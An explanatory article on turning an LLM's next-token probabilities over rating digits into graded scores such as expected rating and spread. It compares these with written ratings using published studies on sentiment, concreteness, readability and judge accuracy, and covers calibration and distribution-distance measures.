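# Next-token probabilities as graded ratings of text, and how well LLM sentiment ratings match human ones

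## How a 1-to-5 rating is read from next-token probabilities

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. Researchers in psychology, political science and computer science use LLMs to rate texts on a numerical scale, such as how positive a review is, how concrete a phrase is or how good an answer is. A model used this way is an LLM rater, though many papers call it an LLM judge.

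When an LLM is asked to rate a text from 1 to 5, it computes a probability for each of the five numbers before it writes one. A researcher can record only the written number, or, if the probabilities are visible, turn them into a graded score with a spread. Some researchers hold that the average of the five numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is a better score than the written number, while others consider the written number more trustworthy. A third view is that neither is a measurement until someone has calibrated it on human labels.

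### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities.

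A model trained only to continue text may follow a request to rate a review with another request, because its training text includes lists of requests. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, until it answers the request. Rating prompts depend on this step because it makes a digit a likely first token of the answer.

### One review, step by step

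Suppose we want a model to rate the review "The food was good, but we waited an hour for it." A typical prompt contains an instruction to rate how positive the review is with a single number, then the scale's labels (1 for very negative, 3 for neutral, 5 for very positive), then the review. Chat software adds a marker for the start of the model's turn. The model processes all of this in one pass and produces logits for the next token, which is the first token of its answer.

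At that position every token in the vocabulary has a logit, including "The", "I" and the line break. The readout keeps only the five rating tokens, "1" to "5". With $z_k$ for the logit of rating $k$, it applies softmax to these five alone:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \exp(z_j)}$$

The five values $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the rating distribution. Invented logits for the restaurant review show the arithmetic:

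| Rating token | Logit | Probability in the rating distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | .004 |
| 2 | 13.0 | .077 |
| 3 | 15.0 | .566 |
| 4 | 14.5 | .343 |
| 5 | 11.0 | .010 |

Three summaries follow from it. The expected rating $\mu$ is the average of the scale points, each weighted by its probability. The modal rating is the scale point with the highest probability, which the model writes if the software always picks the likeliest token. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the spread:

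$$\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k \qquad\quad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{5} (k-\mu)^2\,p_k}$$

For the review, the expected rating is 3.28, the modal rating is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.63. The standard deviation can distinguish distributions that have the same expected rating. For example, the expected rating is 3 whether all the probability is on 3 or is split evenly between 1 and 5, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

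*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) applies the same formulas to a moral psychology questionnaire with answers from 0 to 5. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to 1-to-5 grades for steps in mathematical proofs. The formulas also work with log-probabilities, which commercial interfaces usually return instead of raw logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. As Costa and colleagues point out, this constant cancels in the fraction, so the rating distribution is the same.

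### A published example: "shoot a film"

In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate how concrete 62,889 English expressions are. They gave it a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), with three example words for each end, such as "hope" for 1 and "blackbird" for 5, and told it to answer only with a number. For "shoot a film", the most likely answer was 4, with a probability of .646, followed by 3 (.346), 5 (.006) and 2 (.001).

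Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives 3.654. The four probabilities sum to .999, so dividing by .999 rescales the average to 3.658, which Martínez and colleagues report as 3.66. The most likely rating is 4, and the standard deviation is 0.49. The average also reflects the substantial probability of a 3, which is the main reason to expect it to match human ratings better than the most likely rating does.

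Rescaling hardly changes the score here, and the missing thousandth may just be rounding. It changes the score much more when the digits hold less of the total probability. If a fifth of the probability had gone to other tokens, with the digits in the same proportions, the plain sum would have been 2.93, on the abstract side of the midpoint, while the rescaled score would still be 3.66.

### Where the readout goes wrong

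Ji and colleagues restrict the softmax to the rating tokens because an unrestricted model puts some probability on punctuation, whitespace and unrelated words. Rescaling removes that probability from the score, but it also hides how much there was. If the five digits together hold .98 before rescaling, the rating distribution describes what the model is about to write. If they hold .05, it describes only the rare case in which the model answers with a digit, when the more likely answer is perhaps a refusal or an opening phrase. The total before rescaling is therefore worth checking first and recording with each score.

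Some of the probability that seems to fall outside the ratings may belong to one of them. Many vocabularies have one token for "4" and another for "4" with a space in front, and a program that checks only for the bare digit misses the second. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that grade answers to questions about images, strips leading spaces and similar markers before matching tokens to ratings. If both forms occur at one position, the rating's probability is the sum of the two tokens' probabilities.

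Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely rating can be missing from the list. Costa and colleagues give a missing digit the smallest log-probability on the list. This is the highest value the digit could have had, so it slightly inflates the spread. Kumar and colleagues insert a fixed probability of 0.00001. Licht (2026) inserts zero in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, a study of emotional intensity in political speeches. The choice makes little difference. When Costa and colleagues replaced their rule with a probability near zero, their measure of stability (one divided by the average standard deviation) changed by less than 0.004 in the most affected model. Kumar and colleagues needed their fixed probability for fewer than 0.5% of the answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changing its value had no measurable effect.

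Scores that take more than one token are harder to read from next-token probabilities. The text "3.8" is usually split into the three tokens "3", "." and "8", so the probability of "3" at the first position covers 3, 3.2 and 3.8. "3.85" may split differently depending on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The problem is worse on a scale that runs to 10. If "10" splits into "1" and "0", the first-token probability of "1" mixes the bottom of the scale with the top. Licht avoided this by asking for ratings from 1 to 9 and converting the human annotators' averages from their 0-to-10 scale to match. Whole numbers from 1 to 5 avoid both problems.

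This assumes that the answer starts with the rating. When the model writes reasoning first, the program must find the score in the text, and it can mistake the digit in a phrase like "step 2" for the score. Kumar and colleagues look first for the string "Score:" and take the next digit from 1 to 5. If the string is missing, they look for a digit shortly after the word "score" or "rating", then scan backwards from the end for the last valid digit. They checked 300 outputs by hand and found no errors. Ji and colleagues have the model write its scores in JSON, a standard data format with named fields, then locate the character after the field name and convert its position into a token position. The program must read the logits from one position earlier, because a model predicts each token from the text before it. If the program is off by one, it reads the probabilities for a comma or a quotation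 mark instead of the score.

Reading the probabilities at the score's position does not recover a spread that the model's reasoning has removed. By then the reasoning has often settled on one number, and the probabilities depend on that reasoning. In Gemini 3 Flash Preview, where Licht could not switch reasoning off completely, expected ratings bunched around whole numbers, whereas the other models in the same test gave continuous scores. Different reasoning might have led to a different number, but a single readout does not show this. Asking for the number first is therefore better for a graded score, though whether the first token matches the answer the model then writes is disputed.

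### Which models return the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read the logits for every token in its vocabulary. Access to logits is less consistent for commercial models, and by December 2026 it had become worse for the newest ones.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, obtained next-token probabilities from the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some later OpenAI models restrict access to these probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 accept requests for log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error for any such request.

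Even a permitted request may not return a rating distribution, which requires probabilities for the alternative digits as well as the one the model wrote. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the token they wrote but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.1 returned five. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list when the request enforced a JSON format, while GPT-4.1 returned probabilities with the same setting.

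The GPT-6 models seem even less likely to return probabilities. According to OpenAI's guidance, GPT-6.1 Terra allows the "none" setting but GPT-6.1 Sol does not. If probabilities still require that setting, as they do for GPT-5.2, only Terra could return them. The vendor EvoLink lists log-probabilities among the parameters that GPT-6 Astra rejects.

Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them, and in early 2026 Licht could still read them from a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Later that year, J_Kvt reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none. The reply was that this is intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. Anthropic's interface offers no token probabilities for its Claude models, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026),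 Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November, always reasons before it answers. Most of what is known about rating distributions therefore comes from open-weight models and from commercial models that are a year or two old.

If a model's probabilities aren't available, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Costa and colleagues asked each of the 15 models in their study every question ten times and used the mean and standard deviation of the ten ratings. With 30 questions and 100 role-play characters, this took 30,000 requests per model, while reading the probabilities would have taken 3,000. They also compared the two methods on several smaller OpenAI models, with 50 repetitions per question, and the results agreed well.

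Ten answers give only a coarse estimate of the rating distribution. A rating with a probability of .006, like the 5 for "shoot a film", fails to appear in ten draws about 94% of the time. The temperature setting matters more. Temperature is a number $T$ by which the software divides the logits before it applies softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it, so repeated sampling recovers the original distribution only at a temperature of 1. Costa and colleagues ran their main comparison at 0.1, where the .646 and .346 for "shoot a film" would become .998 and .002, and ten draws would almost certainly all be 4s.

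A researcher can also ask the model to write out a percentage for each scale point. This verbalized distribution works with any model, but the model generates the percentages as new text, and Liu and colleagues stress that they need not match the probabilities from which the model picks its answer.

### Three meanings of calibration

Once there is a rating distribution, the question is whether it is right, and papers use the word "calibrated" for three different properties.

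In the classical sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. This definition requires a correct answer. If the human score is taken as correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash was very poorly calibrated in the study by Kumar and colleagues. It put more than .99 of the probability on a single rating for 83% of the answers it graded, but its rating matched the human one in only 32% of cases. Each answer had just one human score, so annotator noise explains some of the mismatch, but hardly enough to account for a gap of that size.

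Sentiment ratings often have no correct answer, because people disagree about texts such as a review with both praise and complaint. Per-text calibration therefore measures how well the model's rating distribution agrees with the human label distribution, which is the share of annotators who gave the text each rating. If 30% of annotators rated a text 4, the model should put a probability of about .30 on 4. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) interpret token probabilities the same way. They treat a model that answers "yes" to a statement with a probability of .90 as representing a population in which 90% agree.

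The way models work doesn't guarantee that this reading is valid, and Nguyen and colleagues call it an assumption without theoretical backing. They also found that many instruction-tuned models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for statements on which people were far more divided. For example, 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. The share of people who agree is also uncertain, because the statements had 23 raters on average, and with that many raters an observed share of one half has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

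Score-level calibration is how well the scores for a whole set of texts match the human scores in average and in shape, regardless of the distribution for each text. Scores can correlate highly with human ones and still be poorly calibrated in this sense. In Martínez and colleagues' study, expected ratings correlated with human concreteness ratings at .81, close to the ceiling set by the reliability of the human data, but they included more extreme values than the human averages and clustered near whole numbers. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between ranking and scoring. Among 14 tasks, the scores of the open-weight model LLaVA-Critic-7B correlated most highly with human scores on questions about charts, at .51. But on that task, an interval had to span about three points of the four-point range from 1 to 5 to contain the human score nine times out of ten.

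An LLM rater can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if it gives every text the human rating distribution averaged over the whole set, its average score will be right, but its ratings won't distinguish one text from another.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Per-text calibration requires a measure of how far a rating distribution $P$ is from a human label distribution $H$. Common measures differ mainly in whether they account for the order of the ratings.

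The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order. It compares each distribution with their midpoint, $M = (P+H)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,H) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k H_k \log\frac{H_k}{M_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no ratings in common. A rating that no annotator chose doesn't cause a division by zero, because the average of the two distributions is positive wherever either one is. The square root of the divergence is called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

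The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of probability, times the number of scale points it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale it follows from the cumulative sums, where $F_P(k)$ is the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower:

$$W(P,H) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left|F_P(k) - F_H(k)\right|$$

Liu and colleagues divide this distance by its largest possible value, here 4, and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score between 0 and 1. They also use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and ignores the order of the ratings.

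The ranked probability score uses the cumulative sums as well but compares the distribution with one annotator's rating $y$ at a time:

$$\mathrm{RPS}(P,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left(F_P(k) - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\right)^2$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the annotator's rating is $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the annotators gives the score for the text.

Suppose half the annotators rate a review 4 and half rate it 5. Model A splits its probability evenly between 3 and 4, and Model B between 1 and 4. Both put half their probability on a rating no annotator gave, but Model B's error is much larger because a rating of 1 would mean this positive review was very negative.

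| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, natural logarithm | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, base-2 logarithm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logarithm | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base-2 logarithm | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ranked probability score, averaged over annotators | 0.75 | 1.25 |

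Only the Wasserstein distance and the ranked probability score reflect the difference, so they are better for ratings. But the ranked probability score cannot reach zero when annotators disagree. A model that matched the annotators exactly would still score 0.25 on this review, because no single distribution can fit both a 4 and a 5 perfectly. Ranked probability scores can therefore be compared between models on the same texts, but not between datasets with different amounts of disagreement.

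The four Jensen-Shannon rows describe the same pair of distributions, and a paper may report any of them as "JSD", which can stand for the divergence or for the distance, its square root. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) state in *Human-Residual Steering* that they use it for the distance with natural logarithms, which has a maximum of 0.83. The divergence with natural logarithms has a maximum of 0.69, and with base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1 for both. A "JSD" of 0.5 can therefore be a moderate or a severe mismatch, and readers can compare two papers' figures only after checking whether each is a divergence or a distance and which logarithm it uses.

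## The view that the average over the probabilities is the better score

Suppose an LLM rater reads two hotel reviews. For the first, it puts probabilities of .10, .60 and .30 on the ratings 3, 4 and 5. For the second, it puts .35, .60 and .05 on them. The modal rating is 4 for both reviews, so the model writes 4 each time. The expected ratings are 4.2 and 3.7, because most of the remaining probability is on 5 for the first review and on 3 for the second. People who prefer the average hold that this difference contains information about the reviews, which a researcher loses by recording only the written number.

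### Ties and bunching in written ratings

In LLM evaluation, the practice goes back to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries. The prompt described the task, defined one criterion such as coherence, listed evaluation steps that the model had drafted, and ended with a form for the score. On some tasks the models wrote the same score for most texts, such as 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, so the scores barely varied and correlated poorly with human ones. The models also wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many summaries tied. Weighting each possible score by its probability was meant to fix both problems.

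Averaging over the probabilities helped GPT-3.5 noticeably and GPT-4 only slightly. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings for four criteria, Spearman's rank correlation with those ratings rose from .346 to .401 for GPT-3.5 and from .502 to .514 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not return probabilities at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues estimated them from 20 sampled answers per summary.

But Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, fell from .446 to .418 for GPT-4. It compares the number of pairs that two raters order the same way with the number they order in opposite ways. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute the drop to ties in the written scores, which count as neither, so some potential errors go uncounted. Suppose humans have ordered 100 pairs of texts, and the written ratings get 45 right, 15 wrong and tie on 40. The common version of tau that adjusts for ties is then .39. If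 the expected ratings break 60% of the ties correctly, they order 69 pairs correctly and 31 wrongly, and tau is .38, slightly lower despite the added information. GPT-4's drop was larger than that, and sampling noise probably contributed. If a rating distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 20 draws has a standard error of 0.11, which is enough to reverse many close pairs.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) formalises the complaint about ties by proving that two distributions can have the same modal rating but different expected ratings. If both put most of their probability on rating $m$ and the rest, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ respectively, on another rating $a$, then the modal rating is $m$ for both. Their expected ratings are $m + \varepsilon_1(a-m)$ and $m + \varepsilon_2(a-m)$, which differ whenever $\varepsilon_1 \neq \varepsilon_2$. The theorem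 does not show how common such pairs are, or that the difference agrees with human judgement.

They compared the scores a model gave two answers separately with its choice when it saw both together, and counted a conflict whenever the two disagreed. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, written scores conflicted with the direct choice in 23.3% of pairs. The weighting from *G-EVAL* cut this to 15.8%, and their own version, which asks for a score out of 100 and rescales it, cut it to 14.9%. For GPT-4o the three figures were 28.0%, 23.2% and 22.6%. In both models, most of the improvement came from using the probabilities, not from the changes in their own version. However, the measure favours any fine-grained score, because two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the model prefers one answer in the direct choice, and even breaking those ties at random would match the direct choice half the time.

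Probability-weighted scores have since become routine in some fields. In alignment research, for example, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses them to score model answers from 0 to 100, with GPT-4o as the judge.

### Mean, median or mode

The arguments so far show that the average keeps information. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) uses decision theory to explain when the average is the best single number to report. Suppose a text's true label equals $k$ with probability $p_k$, and a researcher has to report one score $a$. The best $a$ depends on how errors are counted.

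If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$\sum_k p_k (k-a)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu-a)^2$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is the same whatever the researcher reports. The second part is zero only if $a$ equals the mean $\mu$, so the expected rating is the best score.

If the penalty is the absolute error, raising $a$ slightly increases the error for every label at or below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every label above it. Moving the score therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies on the side it moves toward, so the best score is the median. If only an exact match counts, the chance of success is $p_a$, and the best score is the mode.

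Lukasik and colleagues illustrate this with the product review "This keybord is suitable for fast typers" and made-up probabilities of .3 for one star, .3 for three and .4 for five. The three summaries come out far apart, and each wins on its own measure:

| Score reported | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | .40 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
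| 3 (median) | .30 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

The mean is also the best score for ranking texts if the penalty for misordering two texts grows with the difference between their labels. This matters because much sentiment research compares how positive groups of texts are and has little use for exact matches.

All of this assumes that $p_k$ is the true probability of each label. Lukasik and colleagues use the model's probabilities instead, arguing that training to predict the next token rewards accurate probabilities. They also sharpened the distribution with a lower temperature, which would have been unnecessary if the probabilities had been exactly right.

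They tested the rules on three sizes of Google's PaLM-2, with 16 sampled answers per text. For the star ratings of Amazon reviews they measured absolute error and so used the median, which reduced the error from .495 to .474 in the smallest model and from .294 to .291 in the largest. For the similarity of two sentences on a 0-to-5 scale they used the mean, which reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 in the smallest model and from .628 to .610 in the largest. These gains are small, but the same similarity scores improved much more on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, from .797 to .889 in the smallest model and from .905 to .961 in the largest.

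### The mean against the mode in 120 comparisons

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran the broadest test, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used GPT-4o and three small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which its developers trained specifically to grade text. The models judged pairs of chatbot answers in which people prefer one answer to the other. The pairs were the 2,985 in RewardBench, which cover chat, safety and reasoning, and the 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous.

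In the setting closest to rating a text, the model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. A correct winner earned one point and a tie half a point. In two other settings the model saw both answers at once and either scored them or named the better one. Every model worked in every setting both with and without a short written explanation before its verdict. Over four parts of RewardBench and MT-Bench, this makes 120 comparisons between the mean and the mode, and the mean was more accurate in 92. The 120 share models and texts, so they are far from independent, but the gains were large where the model scored one answer at a time without an explanation:

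| Model | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Ties account for nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's modal ratings tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. The mean picked the right answer on 72% of those pairs. That 22-point improvement on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 points overall, out of an observed gain of 4.0. Llama-3.1-8B's modal ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of the observed 7.1 points. Where the modal ratings differed, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate. The mean therefore helps mainly by breaking ties, usually correctly, and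 seldom corrects a wrong verdict.

Asking for the written rating on a finer scale did not help when Wang, Zhang and Choi tried a scale from 1 to 99. GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 17% to 20%, and the accuracy of its modal ratings on RewardBench fell to 81.7%. This is partly because models tend to choose round numbers and hardly use many of the 99 options. Rounding the mean to a whole number on the same scale cut GPT-4o's ties to 3% and gave an accuracy of 86.5%. Someone who needs whole-number scores can therefore still compute them from the probabilities. A drawback of the finer scale is that the 20 tokens OpenAI's interface returns held only about .88 to .90 of GPT-4o's probability, so the readout is incomplete.

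Asking for an explanation before the rating narrows the distribution. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings was .103 without an explanation and .039 with one on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original nine-point scale. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the four models, and that of the mode by 1.4. Most of this improvement came from the small models. For GPT-4o, the accuracy of the mean rose by only 0.6 points on RewardBench and fell by 0.4 on MT-Bench. However, small models needed the explanation when they had to choose the better of two answers, so the advice to skip it applies mainly to ratings of single texts.

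The same study also tests the decision theory on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each chatbot answer on five qualities. For GPT-4o, the modal rating was closer to the individual human ratings in absolute error on four of the five qualities, while the mean was closer in squared error on all five. For helpfulness, again on a scale from 0 to 1, the mode had an average absolute error of .218 and a root mean squared error of .311, compared with .221 and .297 for the mean. A researcher who judges the two scores by absolute error may therefore find no advantage for the mean, even though the probabilities are informative. By Wasserstein distance, the full rating distribution was closer to the human label distribution than either single number was, with a distance of .188 for helpfulness.

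### Sampled ratings and their alternatives

Chat software usually samples its answers, so many people never see the modal rating. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. In the most consistent models, 70% to 80% of the ratings matched the most frequent rating for the same answer, compared with only 40% to 50% in Llama 8B and Prometheus. The expected rating doesn't vary this way because it comes from a single pass with no random draw.

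The ratings were also crowded near the top of the scale. GPT-4 had judged one answer to each prompt better and one worse, and some models gave even the worse answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On the 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B rated the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both answers the same rating in more than 42%. A 1-to-10 scale reduced these ties to 27%.

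Girrbach and colleagues then compared three ways of getting a finer score from the model. The first is the probability-weighted rating, here on a scale up to 10. The second is the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether the answer is good. The third is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to identify better answers. The table gives the share of pairs each method ordered correctly, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the written ratings broken at random. The researchers trained probes for only three of these models.

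| Model | Written, 1 to 10 | Weighted | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | .78 | .82 | .74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .76 | .80 | .75 | – |
| Phi-4 | .74 | .80 | .76 | .80 |
| Qwen3 14B | .74 | .64 | .78 | .78 |
| Prometheus 7B | .66 | .00 | .07 | .73 |

For the first three models, the weighted rating is the best method or level with the best, and it needs no training data. It does poorly in the last two rows. Prometheus did not follow the new prompts, so there was no usable number. For Qwen3 14B, Girrbach and colleagues attribute the result to poorly calibrated probabilities. The scale may also have contributed, since a tokenizer that splits "10" would make the best answers count as 1s. Either way, a researcher would have noticed the problem by checking the weighted ratings against the written ones.

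The advantage also depends on the task. When the goal was to match human or GPT-4 ratings of single answers, weighted and written ratings did about equally well: the average correlations were .64 and .63 for Selene-1, .60 and .61 for Llama, and .59 for both in Phi-4. The probability of "yes" did worse, at .52 to .53, because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1. When the task was to rank answers from 22 different models to the same prompt, the weighted rating did better again. For Llama, its correlation was .45, compared with .30 for the written rating. The reference ranking came from GPT-5 mini, so this result shows agreement with another model.

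### A test on readability

These studies mostly concern the quality of chatbot answers. Readability, like sentiment, is a property of a text. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) tested readability ratings on 14 datasets in six languages, using Llama 70B for English and Aya 32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, for the other languages. The expected rating beat the written one on all 14 datasets, significantly on 12, with an average gain of .059 in correlation or accuracy.

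The sizes of the gains fit the explanation by ties. The average gain was .150 on the three datasets where the task was to choose which of two texts is easier to read. It was largest, at .231, for pairs of sentences that often differ by only a word or two. On the 11 datasets where the scores had to correlate with human ratings, the gain averaged .034, and much of that came from a single dataset. For ratings of single texts, a well-defined scale can raise the correlation more than the expected rating does. On seven datasets the human raters had used the European language levels from A1 to C2. Giving the model this scale with its definitions, instead of an arbitrary scale from 1 to 9, raised the correlation there by .125 on average, while using the expected rating added .028.

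### When one rating holds nearly all the probability

Averaging over the probabilities adds little when a model puts nearly all of the probability on one rating. If that rating gets .99, the expected rating on a five-point scale lies within 0.04 of it. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually put at least that much on one rating. Lukasik and colleagues found that the benefit of averaging shrank as models grew, and in some cases the spread of the models' answers shrank too.

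Zawistowski (2024), in *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM*, ran into the same problem on SummEval. At temperatures up to 1, the expected and written ratings nearly coincided because the models put almost all the probability on one answer. He therefore raised the temperature to 10, which makes a rating that was 99 times as likely as its neighbour only 1.6 times as likely. For relevance, the correlation with human ratings rose from .457 to .555 in Mixtral and from .064 to .284 in the much smaller Mistral 7B.

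However, a temperature of 10 pulls every score towards the middle of the scale, so the scores can rank texts but no longer estimate the rating that people would give. Some of the gain also had little to do with the texts. The models answered with letters from A to E, and Mistral's choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed them. When Zawistowski averaged the results of two opposite orders, the written rating's correlation rose from .064 to .245, while the expected rating's rose only from .284 to .295, so the expected rating's advantage shrank from .22 to .05. Much of that advantage had therefore come from diluting Mistral's bias towards certain positions in the list.

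Still, even small differences in probability can help with ranking, which needs only the order of the scores. When GPT-4o explained itself before rating, its distributions were narrow, and its modal ratings tied on 13% of the RewardBench pairs. The mean was correct on 64% of those pairs, and total accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.4%. So the objection applies more to the size of each score than to the order of the texts. With such a model, using the mean will barely change the average sentiment of a thousand reviews, but it may help a researcher sort them.

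### Unequal steps and mixed texts

An average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi note that every method based on expected values makes this assumption, whereas the mode and the median depend only on the order of the ratings. The assumption can decide which of two texts scores higher. Suppose a model puts all its probability on 4 for one review, and for another puts .4 on 3 and .6 on 5. The expected ratings are 4.0 and 4.2, so the second review scores higher. But if the step from 4 to 5 is only half as large as the step from 3 to 4, the top rating should count as 4.5, and the second review averages 3.9, below the first.

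The expected rating assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced. Anyone who averages several annotators' ratings makes the same assumption, as do Grossman and Chen when they convert the six language levels into the numbers 1 to 6. If the target is an average of human ratings, the expected rating therefore adds no new assumption. If the researcher treats the scale only as a ranking, the median is the consistent choice, but because it is a whole number, it brings back many of the ties.

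A more serious problem for sentiment is that one number cannot distinguish mixed texts from neutral ones. A model might split its probability evenly between 1 and 5 for "The acting was superb and the script was dreadful" and put all of it on 3 for "The film opens on Friday and lasts two hours." Both texts would then have an expected rating of 3. Here the average loses information, as the mode does in the theorem by Wang, Song and colleagues. The modal rating is not much better, because a tiny difference in probability would determine whether the mixed review was rated very negative or very positive. Reporting the standard deviation with the average would distinguish the two texts in this example.

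Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how far rating distributions were from having a single peak, as the share of probability needed to fill the dips. On the nine-point scale without an explanation, this share was about .01 for GPT-4o and at most .04 for Llama-3.1-8B, so splits between the two ends hardly occurred. The spread of the distributions also reflected human disagreement only weakly. For GPT-4o on HelpSteer2, the standard deviations of the model's and the human ratings correlated at .24 for helpfulness, .36 for correctness and .32 for coherence, and not at all for complexity and verbosity.

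Those texts were chatbot answers, and film reviews may produce wider splits. But a model can also treat 3 as the right rating for a text with equal praise and complaint. It then puts nearly all its probability on 3 for both the mixed and the neutral sentence about the film, so neither the average nor the spread distinguishes them. Asking for separate ratings of how positive and how negative the text is avoids this, because the mixed review should score high on both and the neutral one low on both.

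## The view that the model's written answer is more trustworthy

An expected rating depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Some critics worry that the program may read these at a position where the model isn't about to give its rating, so they prefer the answer the model writes. Others worry that even at the right position, the probabilities may be too concentrated to represent a range of opinion, so they ask the model to write out percentages.

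### When the first token is not the answer

Instruction-tuned models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure", or decline to answer. A program can still read the probabilities of the answer options at the first token, and one option always has the highest probability. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how often that option matches the one the model chooses in its written answer.

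The researchers put 414 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to six open-weight models, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and three from Mistral AI. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. Some prompts only asked the model to select an option, while others told it to start its answer with a single letter. To identify which option each written answer chose, the researchers labelled 2,070 answers by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. It classified 99% of the rest correctly.

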